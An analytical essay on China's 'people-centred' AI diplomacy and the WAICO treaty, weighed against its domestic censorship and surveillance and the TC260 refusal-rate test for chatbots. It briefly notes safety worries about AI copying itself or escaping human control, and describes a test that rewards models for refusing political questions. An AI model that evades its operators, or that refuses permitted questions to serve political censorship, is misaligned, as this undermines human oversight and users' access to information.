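# China's "people-centred, AI for good" diplomacy and its domestic censorship and surveillance

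## What China proposes and how it defends its record

Since October 2023 the Chinese government has promoted its own proposals for the global governance of artificial intelligence (AI). Its officials say AI should be "people-centred" (以人为本) and develop "for good" (智能向善). President Xi Jinping announced these principles that year, and Chinese ministries followed with action plans. On 16 July 2026 representatives of 29 states signed a treaty in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

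Human-rights groups and the US government say that this language masks censorship and surveillance inside China. Chinese officials answer that every state has a sovereign right to regulate technology on its own territory. The two sides mostly judge by different standards, so they tend to repeat the same arguments. But it is hard for Beijing to reject its own written commitments as a standard, and evidence can at least partly settle whether Chinese practice meets them.

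The standing committee of China's legislature ratified the WAICO agreement on 6 November 2026, according to the state news agency Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that China was the first to ratify and that WAICO had 38 founding members, according to Yicai's *中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026). Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam were among the later signatories, on 31 July, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

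### From a statement of principles to a treaty

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative (the 2023 Initiative) on 18 October 2023 in Beijing, at a forum for countries in the Belt and Road programme of Chinese-backed infrastructure. The official English text, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), has a preamble and eleven paragraphs of recommendations, ranging from human control of AI and risk-based testing to open-source sharing and a larger voice for developing countries. The ministry's summary from the same day, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), highlights the people-centred approach, opposition to exclusive groups of countries, risk testing, a possible UN institution and aid to poorer states. It omits privacy and non-discrimination, which each have a paragraph in the full text.

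China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang (2023), then asked the Secretary-General in *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* to circulate the Initiative as a General Assembly document. Circulation gave the Initiative an audience but did not make it legally binding.

China next turned to capacity-building, meaning the training, infrastructure and expertise a country needs to build or regulate AI for itself. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on the subject by consensus. That September Foreign Minister Wang Yi presented the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All, which offered developing countries training and joint projects. The plan set the pattern for China's later AI diplomacy, which combines general principles with practical help.

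A longer document, the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), followed at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. Its 13 points deal mostly with computing infrastructure, data, energy, technical standards and industrial use, but they also call on countries to safeguard personal privacy, remove discrimination and bias from training data, and respect national sovereignty. Point 9 calls on public bodies to lead the world in adopting AI and to "strictly enforce data and privacy protection" while doing so. It therefore treats the state as a user of AI with its own duties, as well as a regulator of companies.

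A year later Xi opened the same conference in person. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi (2026) urged all countries to take a people-centred approach and keep AI "always under human control". He also said that humanity's common values must shape the values of AI. He offered 5,000 places in training and seminar programmes for developing countries over five years, AI cooperation centres with six regional groupings, and a Chinese AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. On the same day China released a plan on AI ethics. According to CADE's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance*, the plan supports research on privacy protection and bias reduction, and calls for governance suited to each country's circumstances.

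The treaty dates from the day before the speech. Magliveras, a professor of public international law at the University of the Aegean, has analysed its articles. Under Article 2, members are to develop and apply AI with a human-centric approach, make it available to all, widen cooperation, narrow the gap between countries in access to AI, and deal with its risks together. Article 3 confines the organisation to civilian AI and lists its tasks, which include matching suppliers with buyers among the members, building capacity, and aligning national strategies, governance rules and technical standards.

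WAICO has two organs, a Council that takes the decisions and a Secretariat. The Council needs two-thirds of all members for a quorum and decides by consensus. If consensus fails "after every effort", it can decide by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. If the 29 original signatories were the members, the quorum would be 20, and if only those 20 voted, 14 votes would carry a decision. Its money comes from annual contributions on a scale modelled on the Universal Postal Union's, but the Council may also accept funds from governments, companies and individuals. A member can leave on a year's notice.

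The agreement enters into force after three ratifications, so it needs two besides China's. Magliveras considers this low threshold a weakness because WAICO could start with very few members and stay that small if the other signatories lose interest. He also describes WAICO as a project that China alone has devised and so far carried out.

The treaty's short list of organs suggests that it will do little to bind China to its principles. There is no court, inspectorate or complaints body, unless the Council later creates one. The omission seems deliberate. *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (孙 and 周, 2026), a Xinhua report on the organisation's plans, says that membership would place no unnecessary constraints on a country's AI development and would leave it free to work with others.

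WAICO is in some tension with China's earlier diplomacy. In 2023 China supported discussions inside the UN framework about an international institution for AI, but WAICO operates outside the UN system, as Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) notes. UN Secretary-General António Guterres did not object. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him calling WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative.

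### Five commitments that evidence can test

Since the treaty is thin on rights, the 2023 Initiative is still the best place to look for specific undertakings. Its drafters wrote in the form "we should" and "we oppose", addressing all countries, China included. Five of the undertakings are definite enough to compare with what the Chinese state and Chinese companies do:

1. Rights and interests. AI development should proceed on the premise of "respecting the rights and interests of humanity".
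2. Privacy. Countries should "ensure personal privacy and data security" when they develop and apply AI, and China opposes the illegal collection and use of personal information.
3. Non-discrimination. Developers and users should avoid bias and discrimination by ethnicity, belief, nationality or gender, from data collection through to the use of the finished product.
4. Manipulation and disinformation. China opposes the use of AI for "manipulating public opinion" and for spreading disinformation.
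5. Host-country law. Anyone who supplies AI products and services to other countries should respect their sovereignty and "strictly abide by their laws".

Commitment 3 is the strictest of the commitments because it covers every stage of a product's life and has no exception for security or for practices that national law allows. A system that singles out one ethnic group for police attention would breach it under almost any interpretation.

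Commitment 2 is looser than it looks because its second half covers only "illegal" data collection. If a Chinese statute authorises the police to collect someone's face or location data, that half of the commitment doesn't apply. The first half, on ensuring personal privacy, has no such qualifier.

Commitment 4's reference to "manipulating public opinion" appears in the paragraph on sovereignty, in the same sentence as interference in other countries' internal affairs. A Chinese diplomat could fairly argue that the sentence covers only what states do to each other, not how a government manages opinion at home. But the wording does not specify foreign public opinion, so China's domestic and overseas records both seem relevant.

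Commitment 5 protects governments more than their citizens. A Chinese firm can sell a surveillance system to a state where the law permits mass surveillance without breaching the commitment's wording.

### The meaning of "people-centred"

The meaning of Commitment 1 depends on who the people in "people-centred" are. The Chinese phrase, *yi ren wei ben*, means roughly "taking people as the root" and is much older than the AI debate. The leadership of Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, adopted it in 2003 as a slogan for development that would serve people's welfare as well as growth. In that tradition, a policy is people-centred if the population ends up better off. A human-rights lawyer is likely to read the phrase instead as a promise that each person has claims the state may not override. English versions of the WAICO agreement allow both readings. Magliveras writes of a "human-centric approach",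 while China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) has "people-centered principle".

The 2023 Initiative leans towards the collective sense. The rights and interests in Commitment 1 belong to "humanity", and a later paragraph refers to the "legitimate rights and interests of various groups". The clearest individual right in the Initiative is personal privacy. Chinese AI ethics already had more individual language in the *Beijing AI Principles* of 2019, which the Chinese Academy of Sciences researcher Zeng Yi helped to write. Those principles include respect for human privacy, dignity, freedom and autonomy. The Initiative's recommendations on rights include privacy but not the other three.

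The 2023 Initiative and the 2025 Action Plan have some larger omissions. Neither mentions freedom of expression or a right of access to information. The Initiative lists "freedom" once among humanity's common values but does not require anyone to provide it. Neither document mentions surveillance by name or provides a remedy for people harmed by AI systems.

Point 11 of the 2025 Action Plan partly fills the gap by calling on countries to fulfil their commitments under the Global Digital Compact, which UN member states adopted in September 2024. Those commitments include respecting human rights online and refraining from internet shutdowns. China has therefore endorsed, by reference, stronger promises than it spelled out in the plan.

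### One word for safety and security

Another Chinese word explains why officials see no contradiction between content control and responsible AI. *Anquan* (安全) means both "safety", as in a machine that does not hurt its user, and "security", as in the security of a state, so official translators have to choose each time. The English text of the 2023 Initiative calls for AI that is "secure, reliable, controllable, and equitable". The 2025 Action Plan states the same goal as "safety, reliability, controllability, and fairness".

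Commitment 1 has two premises: respect for rights and "ensuring social security". The Chinese phrase for the second, *shehui anquan*, means the safety and good order of society, not pensions, as an English reader might assume. The sentence that promises respect for rights therefore also contains the usual ground for limiting them. *Anquan* also has a political meaning. In 2014 Xi set out a "holistic" concept of national security founded on political security, which in this usage means the rule of the Communist Party and the socialist system.

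The AI Safety Governance Framework, a guide to AI risks and countermeasures, covers all of these meanings. China's national cybersecurity standards committee published the first version in September 2024 to implement the 2023 Initiative, according to the introduction to SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024). The risks it lists include generated content that endangers national and ideological security, as well as a future AI that copies itself and tries to seize control from humans. Version 2.0 came out in September 2025. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes growing concern in that version about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control, alongside the party's "unwavering focus" on information content. Version 3.0 followed on 14 September 2026.

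The Framework treats content control as one part of carrying out the Initiative. This link matters to the dispute because it would be convenient for Chinese diplomats if the foreign proposals and the domestic content rules were separate.

Chinese scholars who advise on policy generally present the combination as ordinary good governance. In 2019, an expert committee chaired by Xue Lan of Tsinghua University produced national AI principles that put fairness and privacy next to "secure and controllable" AI. The principles also included "agile governance", the idea that regulators should adjust rules quickly as the technology changes, and the 2023 Initiative uses the same phrase. An expert surnamed Hong told China Daily that Framework 2.0 was China's response to "consensus concepts such as trustworthy AI and AI for good". *New Coordinates for Global AI Governance, Read Through a Single Statement*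 (2026), from the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, summarises a reading of the 2026 conference's closing statement by Yao Xu of Fudan University, who makes the balance between development and security one of four themes.

This is partly reasonable. Every regulator worries about some kinds of output, such as instructions for weapons or sexual images of children, and developers block these with much the same filters and training methods they would use to block political speech. But users in any country benefit when a model stops giving dangerous medical advice, while the ruling party is the main beneficiary when a model declines to discuss its record. Using one word for both kinds of protection makes it easy to defend political censorship by pointing to the protection of users.

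### The official defence

China bases its case on sovereignty. Xi gave the classic statement of this principle in December 2015, when he told an internet conference in Wuzhen that each country has the right to choose its own path of online development and its own model of regulation. Diplomats call this cyber sovereignty and have applied it to AI almost unchanged. Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), the closing statement of the July conference, calls for respect for differences in "histories, cultures, social systems and forms of civilization". Asked on 19 August about US pressure on countries to stay out of rival AI groupings, the spokesperson Lin Jian said that all countries may choose their partners "in light of their national conditions and development needs", as quoted in Xinhua's *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI* (2026).

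China's second defence is that responsible governments regulate AI. Guo Jiakun said on 15 September 2026 that China was improving its laws, policies and ethical rules to prevent abuse and to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable", according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). He was answering a question about American technology leaders who wanted to slow AI down, which helped his case because the calls for caution came from his critics' own industry. The argument has force, since Germany makes Holocaust denial a crime and the European Union has a binding AI Act, yet few people think this disqualifies Europeans from advocating human-centred technology.

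Sovereignty determines who may make the law in China, but not whether that law, or the way officials apply it, fits the commitments China has urged on other countries. The sovereignty argument is a strong defence under Commitments 2 and 5, which partly defer to national law. It is much weaker under Commitment 3, in which China asked all countries to avoid ethnic and religious discrimination and made no exception for itself.

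Officials also answer criticism of China's human rights record by emphasising development. In a 2016 white paper on the right to development, the Chinese government described the rights to subsistence and development as the primary, basic human rights. On that view, bringing AI to clinics and farms in poor countries advances human rights, and withholding chips undermines them. Wang and Jiang, research assistants at a Fudan University centre, see the main problem of AI governance as an imbalance in which a few countries and companies hold the computing power, data and models, while most developing countries lack infrastructure and face high costs. *China advances global AI governance in a comprehensive manner* (2026), from the party newspaper People's Daily, presents open models as proof that China shares its technology. It cites Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters that anyone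 can download, and puts total downloads of Chinese open models at more than 10 billion.

The supply of cheap AI is probably the most persuasive part of China's case for many of the governments that signed in Shanghai. It does not answer the original complaint, because a state can supply cheap AI abroad while restricting speech at home, and it does not need those restrictions to supply the AI.

China also accuses the United States of double standards. Xi told the Shanghai conference that countries should oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, evidently referring to US export controls on advanced chips. *China Opposes Technical Blockade in AI* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Lin Jian had spoken against technological blockades the day before. Critics of Beijing would say that China's own concept of security is rather stretched, since it extends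 to ideology. On surveillance, Chinese officials have been able to point since 2013 to documents leaked by Edward Snowden, which showed the US National Security Agency collecting communications on a vast scale. The evidence for this is strong and weakens Washington's standing as a judge, but it has no bearing on whether China keeps its own promises.

The last argument is that Chinese people want the order their government provides. Surveys do show unusual enthusiasm for AI in China. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, using polling by Ipsos, found that 83% of respondents in China saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products, compared with 39% in the United States. Fear is unlikely to explain the Chinese figure, because people have little reason to lie to a pollster about whether they like translation apps, and the figures for Indonesia and Thailand were nearly as high. But Ipsos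 was asking about AI products, so the result is little evidence of whether people consent to censorship or police surveillance.

The doubts are much more serious on political questions. *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (Carter, Carter and Schick, 2024) compared direct questions with list experiments, in which respondents see several statements and report only how many they agree with, not which ones. Half of the respondents get an extra, sensitive statement, and the difference between the two groups' averages gives the share who agree with it. When asked directly, more than 90% of respondents supported the Communist Party. In the list experiments, support fell to between 50% and 70%, which the researchers regard as an upper bound. That is still a majority or close to it, so the claim of popular support has some basis, though it is much weaker than the headline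 polls suggest.

Scholars work under the same pressure, so it is hard to know how far the published agreement among Chinese experts reflects what they think. In the summer of 2024 Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua, wrote a post on the social network Weibo criticising a government proposal for a national internet ID, which Lao compared to fitting a monitor to everyone's online activity. The post soon disappeared from the site.

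## Who rejects the claim and who cooperates anyway

Human-rights groups start from cases like Lao's. On 2 July 2026 the New York-based Human Rights Foundation (HRF) urged caution about any AI cooperation between Washington and Beijing. HRF (2026) warned against mistaking the lack of visible opposition to AI in China for public consensus, since the state has silenced the journalists, lawyers and labour advocates who would have voiced opposition. If that is right, officials alone decide what the people want, which is a practical problem for the "people-centred" claim however the term is defined.

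### The case from human-rights groups

Yaqiu Wang, who used to research China for Human Rights Watch, has made the most detailed criticism of the diplomatic texts. Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, found that both Chinese policy papers and the statements China has negotiated with other governments give a lot of space to sovereignty, development and relations between states, very little to civil society, and none to free expression or access to information. Wang worries that if enough governments adopt this language, people will come to see cross-border digital services as answerable to the local state first, and to international human-rights standards second or not at all.

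Wang is right about the documents China wrote itself, but China has also endorsed stronger ones. On 21 March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 78/265, an American draft on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, and China was among its more than 120 co-sponsors. The resolution calls on states to stop using AI systems that are "impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights law". It also says that people's offline rights apply online, throughout the life of an AI system. The resolution isn't legally binding, but China chose to co-sponsor it, which makes it hard for Beijing to call human-rights language in AI governance a foreign imposition.

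Some of Wang's other evidence is weaker. Wang counts against China its failure to sign the Council of Europe's AI convention when it opened in September 2024. Outside Europe, only states that had helped draft the convention could sign it then, and China had not. Wang also notes that China refused to endorse a text on military AI in Seoul the same month. That is a fairer point, though neither China nor the United States endorsed the one from the follow-up summit in Spain in early 2026.

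Human Rights in China (HRIC), another New York group, asked in its July 2026 digital rights report whether China's growing role could make political censorship look like a normal part of AI safety and security (HRIC, 2026). The group has reason to fear this, since China's own safety framework already lists ideological content among its risks. WAICO's members have not agreed to any content rules, but HRIC is concerned that technical standards and popular models could gradually spread the practice without a vote.

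Oiwan Lam, an editor at the citizen-media network Global Voices, focuses instead on Chinese law in the network's *The Chinese lesson on the human rights approach to AI* (2026). Lam credits China with fairly good rules on consent, personal data and addictive algorithms, but finds that they restrain companies and not the state. This is slightly overstated, because China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 also covers state bodies and requires them to stay within their legal powers. However, the law lets them collect data without telling people if notice would impede their duties, and the lead regulator is itself part of the party-state. An ordinary person would therefore struggle to use the law against the state.

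Chinese officials tend to respond to such criticism by citing Western conduct. This response works less well against rights groups than against governments, because the groups criticise Western governments too. Amnesty International has campaigned against police facial recognition in New York since 2021. Lam's article covers British police buying facial-recognition technology that Israeli intelligence had used in Gaza, and American agencies using AI to find undocumented immigrants. Article 19, a London free-expression group, concluded in a 2024 study that China's digital cooperation with Cambodia, Malaysia, Nepal and Thailand was helping to spread digital repression. But the governments of those countries chose to cooperate, and Article 19 holds them responsible as well.

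### Washington's two kinds of argument

The US government uses some of the same language as the rights groups, but mixes it with arguments about power. Its objections about competition would apply to a democratic China too, whereas objections about rights do not depend on how advanced Chinese AI is.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 complains that Chinese companies have tried to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance, which is at least partly an objection about rights. The same passage criticizes international bodies for proposing burdensome regulation, which has little to do with rights in China. Two months later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI. This position would rule out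 a UN regulator regardless of which country designed it.

The response to WAICO has been mostly competitive. By August 2026 the State Department had drafted a letter warning the 35 countries that had signed its AI Opportunity Statement against "duplicative initiatives", according to *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026). The draft mentioned neither China nor WAICO, and the department had not sent it by mid-August. It included an argument about loyalty: "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". The United States also has its own grouping to protect, Pax Silica, which it launched in December 2025 to secure AI supply chains. By August, Pax Silica had 25 signatories, including Japan, Britain and India.

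Meanwhile, Washington has been negotiating with Beijing about AI directly. After Xi's visit to the White House in September 2026, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting serious incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official versions of the announcement. They are nearly identical, except that the Chinese version says "AI" and the American one says "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. Neither includes censorship or surveillance in the dialogue's purpose. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to report.

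On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that the two sides expected to swap methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. At the meeting, Trump opposed global rules that could stifle AI, and Xi asked for coordination on security risks, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

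A day later, Bessent announced the most concrete result, saying both presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. In the same interview, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he defended limits on chip sales and said American labs had to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. His account is the main evidence for the agreement so far. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi asked for AI to stay under human control, but EconoTimes found no specific safety mechanism in the Chinese foreign ministry's version.

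This doesn't make American criticism of Chinese censorship false, but it suggests that the administration is willing to set the subject aside when it wants a deal, as HRF warned in July. It also lets Chinese officials easily dismiss rights criticism as a cover for rivalry, which is most likely to hurt activists who had nothing to do with that rivalry.

### What the governments that signed wanted

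Most governments in the developing world are mainly concerned with getting access to AI. In 2024 the great powers were not yet divided over this. China's resolution on AI capacity-building that July, 78/311, had more than 140 co-sponsors, including the United States, and China had backed an American resolution on AI a few months earlier. In December 2024 China and Zambia set up a Group of Friends at the UN, an informal caucus of countries that promotes training and infrastructure for AI.

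The first WAICO signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African states and twelve Asian states, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). No major Western democracy signed. Many other governments attended the conference that week but did not sign. The Shanghai government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) counts official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations there.

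The leaders who spoke in Shanghai mostly asked for practical things. Cambodia's Hun Manet wanted developing countries to have more access to advanced models and computing power. Thailand's Anutin Charnvirakul wanted help against online scams and human trafficking. Kazakhstan's Kassym-Jomart Tokayev offered to host a regional office, according to a summary in Caixin Global (2026).

China's training offer is quite small compared with these hopes. Its 1,000 places a year, split evenly among the 134 members of the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, would give each country seven or eight. China's free AI models reach much further. Alibaba's Qwen family passed three billion downloads in six months, compared with 418 million for Google's open models across 2026, according to figures from the model-sharing site Hugging Face cited in *China's AI alliance keeps growing*.

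The WAICO treaty doesn't require members to endorse the way China governs AI at home, and at least one founding member, Brazil, is moving in another direction. Its Senate passed an AI bill in December 2024 that would let people demand an explanation of an automated decision and challenge it. A government can also belong to both WAICO and American-led groupings, at least until it receives Washington's letter. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, thinks WAICO may appeal to countries that cannot afford the best American models and are tired of taking rules from institutions they didn't build. Johanna Costigan says in the same forum that most of the world fits this description.

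There is some evidence on the other side. Wang quotes the current action plan of the Forum on China-Africa Cooperation, in which the African side promises "firm support" on China's core interests. In October 2022, the UN Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17 against a request by Western states only to hold a debate on Xinjiang. Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Cameroon, Cuba, Venezuela and Sudan voted with China, and Brazil and Malaysia abstained. All nine have since signed up to WAICO.

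The vote came almost four years before the treaty, so WAICO didn't create these governments' reluctance to criticise China. Some depend on China, and others dislike the council examining any country. WAICO's members seem to accept China's domestic model because they consider it none of their business rather than because they admire it, though the difference may not matter much to someone in Xinjiang.

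These governments also don't speak for everyone who lives under them. The UN's first global dialogue on AI governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, received more than 1,500 submissions. Most of the non-governmental groups ranked safety first, while governments ranked capacity-building first, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026).

António Guterres has his own reasons for being friendly to WAICO. He wants a UN fund for AI in poor countries, and more than 20 states, including China, have joined his network of training centres. In Shanghai he said that "every nation needs a seat at the table", Xinhua reported. He praised China's open models and asked for shared rules, based on international law, on testing and liability. In 2019 Kenneth Roth, then director of Human Rights Watch, criticised this kind of diplomacy, faulting Guterres for his public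 silence on abuses, including the mass detention of Muslims in Xinjiang. The case for Guterres is that the UN would have no AI fund without China, which supplies most of the free models. But he did not mention freedom of expression in Shanghai, and it is hard to see what he would have lost by doing so.

The Strategist's *Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive* (2026), from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), expresses doubt that any of this will last. It compares WAICO to the treaty against weapons in space that China and Russia proposed in 2008, which few countries took up. The comparison isn't very close, because the treaty would have required states to give something up, whereas WAICO offers them benefits.

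### Safety researchers who work with Chinese colleagues

Some Western researchers cooperate with China out of concern for safety rather than development. They think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping human control, and that a catastrophe that began in one country would spread to others.

The best-known forum is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which has brought together scientists such as Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao since October 2023. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, they proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as helping to build weapons of mass destruction, or copying or improving itself without human approval. They compared their work to scientific contacts during the Cold War. Concordia AI, an organisation in Beijing, does much of the translating between the two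 research communities and publishes reports on Chinese safety work. Its founder, Brian Tse, argued in Time magazine in August 2025 that American policymakers were wrong to use supposed Chinese indifference to safety as an excuse for their own.

The argument for keeping safety cooperation separate from disputes over censorship is that people can agree on a practice without agreeing on the values behind it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, including Zeng Yi, made this case in a 2020 paper on cross-cultural cooperation in AI ethics. For example, a test for whether a model will explain how to culture a pathogen works the same way in Shanghai and London, and neither side has to discuss Tiananmen to run it. In 2025 Ben Bucknall and colleagues examined whether cooperation between rivals in different areas of technical safety research would speed up dangerous capabilities, leak sensitive information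 or give the other side an opening to do harm. They thought shared protocols and methods for verifying agreements were the most suitable areas. They considered security risks, but not the risk of making a repressive government look respectable.

ASPI's researchers think that is a serious omission. In *'AI safety' needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse* (The Strategist, December 2025), they argued that Silicon Valley's idea of safety covers chatbots that encourage self-harm but leaves out abuse by governments, and that the Chinese state defines safety in a way that puts the regime's security before human wellbeing. They want democracies to ban undisclosed political censorship in AI and restrict exports of surveillance tools.

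Visitors' accounts of how seriously China takes AI safety differ, partly because of whom they talk to. Alvin Wang Graylin, one of the Asia Society's contributors in Shanghai, heard from people close to the regulators that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information, and concluded that proposals about loss of control would make no progress. Paul Triolo, writing in the same publication about the same conference, thought the safety community had advanced considerably in a year. A leading safety researcher joked to him that Xi's remarks on the subject "could have been written by me". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies partly supports both views. She wrote for DigiChina that the speech was Xi's first known mention of the danger of losing control specifically of AI, but she was not sure that he meant what Western researchers mean by it.

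Chinese institutions also make it difficult to separate the two subjects completely. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which Triolo regards as perhaps the country's most capable evaluator of advanced models, also develops such models with government support. A Western team that wants to compare tests for biological misuse can't choose a Chinese counterpart with no ties to the state.

On balance, the researchers seem right that narrow technical work lends censorship very little legitimacy. The danger is that the two countries could define safety incidents too broadly. Graylin recommends that they agree on a common list of incident types, with thresholds for reporting them, modelled on the 1972 agreement to prevent collisions between American and Soviet warships. A list limited to model theft, cyberattacks and systems that evade their operators would not help Chinese censors. But if it also includes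 "harmful content" that each side defines for itself, American officials will have accepted that political speech can be a safety incident. The governments have yet to publish what counts as an incident for their new channel.

### Whose people, and which standard

WAICO's members can mostly accept a collective reading of "people-centred", but rights groups cannot. If a city installed face-recognition cameras and theft fell by a third, the cameras would count as people-centred on the collective reading. On the rights reading, that would also depend on whether a resident could find out what information the police hold on her and get mistakes corrected.

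China's record at the UN is less one-sided than either camp implies. It voted for the 1986 Declaration on the Right to Development, which only the United States voted against. Beijing often cites the declaration, whose second article calls "the human person", meaning the individual, the central subject of development. China also joined the consensus at the 1993 World Conference on Human Rights in Vienna, where governments agreed that a lack of development does not justify cutting back human rights.

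The parties also measure consistency in different ways. Wang, for example, compares China's practice with its texts, including statements it has signed with others. This comparison is limited because the texts are vague and China's own drafts do not mention freedom of expression.

Chinese officials prefer to judge censorship and surveillance by Chinese law. The constitution promises freedom of speech in Article 35 and privacy of correspondence in Article 40, which makes this a more demanding standard than many foreigners assume. But Article 40 has an exception for state security, and Article 51 forbids citizens to use their freedoms against the interests of the state. No Chinese court can strike down a statute for violating the constitution, so a practice can be lawful simply because the party wanted it to be.

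Rights organisations appeal to international law, above all the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Under the covenant, a state may restrict speech only by law, for a listed purpose such as national security or public order, and only as far as necessary. China signed it on 5 October 1998 but has never ratified it, so the treaty's detailed rules do not bind it. Under the law of treaties, China must still avoid defeating the covenant's object and purpose until it makes clear that it will not ratify. Lawyers disagree about how much this duty requires, especially 28 years after signing.

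The choice of standard therefore matters a great deal for censorship and less for privacy, which appears in all three standards. It matters least for ethnic discrimination, because the 2023 Initiative rejects such discrimination, Article 4 of the Chinese constitution prohibits it, and China has been a full party to the UN convention against racial discrimination since 1981.

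## How China controls what AI models say

China's published regulations specify what a chatbot may not say, which makes political control of AI easier to document than most censorship. The main regulation is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued it with six other agencies in July 2023, three months before Xi announced the 2023 Initiative.

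Article 4 requires AI services to uphold core socialist values, an official list that includes prosperity, democracy and patriotism. It bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity and social stability. Like EU rules, it also requires providers to act against discrimination by ethnicity, belief, nationality or gender, respect privacy, and make their output more accurate and reliable. The article sets no order of priority for duties that conflict. For example, an accurate account of the killings in Beijing in June 1989 would harm the nation's image, and a provider that published one could hardly rely on the accuracy requirement for protection.

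Article 2 limits the Measures to services offered to the public in mainland China. Companies and universities that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there are exempt. A Chinese company therefore has no duty under the Measures to censor a model it serves only to Brazilians, but training one model for both markets is cheaper than training two.

### From the law to a pass mark

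Any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file with the CAC before launch. DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot were among the 346 services on the register by the end of March 2025, according to Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). Eleven months later there were 796, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*. The regulator also checks services after launch. In July 2026 it announced that the first phase of a clean-up campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a digest by the law firm Merits & Tree. That total covers every kind of violation, so it is a poor guide to how many cases were political.

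Companies know what the assessment involves because the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published the requirements in February 2024. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of core socialist values, a category that includes terrorism and pornography as well as subversion, and nine are kinds of discrimination. The rest concern business conduct, other people's rights, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), national standard GB/T 45654-2025, followed on 1 November 2025 with the same list and thresholds.

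Under both documents, a company writes two banks of at least 500 questions each. One bank contains questions its model should refuse, covering the 17 risks in the first two groups. The other contains questions the model should answer, including some on China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs". The tester draws at least 300 questions from each bank. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first sample and no more than 5% of the second.

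With exactly 300 questions in each sample, a model passes if it refuses at least 285 of the forbidden questions and answers at least 285 of the permitted ones. A passing model therefore refuses between 47.5% and 52.5% of all 600 questions, and a model that refuses or answers everything fails.

In a further test, the tester draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be free of all 31 risks, which is fairly lenient. Companies also keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords and update it weekly. The minimum numbers for each risk add up to only 2,500, so companies choose most of the keywords themselves.

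The standard is formally softer than its predecessor. The "T" in its number marks it as recommended, and the refusal thresholds are now in an appendix "for reference". The 90% rule is still a requirement in the main text, and a company that needs the CAC's approval has good reason to meet the thresholds anyway. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped to draft the new version.

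Parts of the standard support the official claim that China regulates AI for users' benefit. For example, people must be able to stop a company from training on their conversations, in no more than four clicks if the setting is in a menu. Models should also answer all questions except those that are "obviously extreme" or that obviously seek illegal content.

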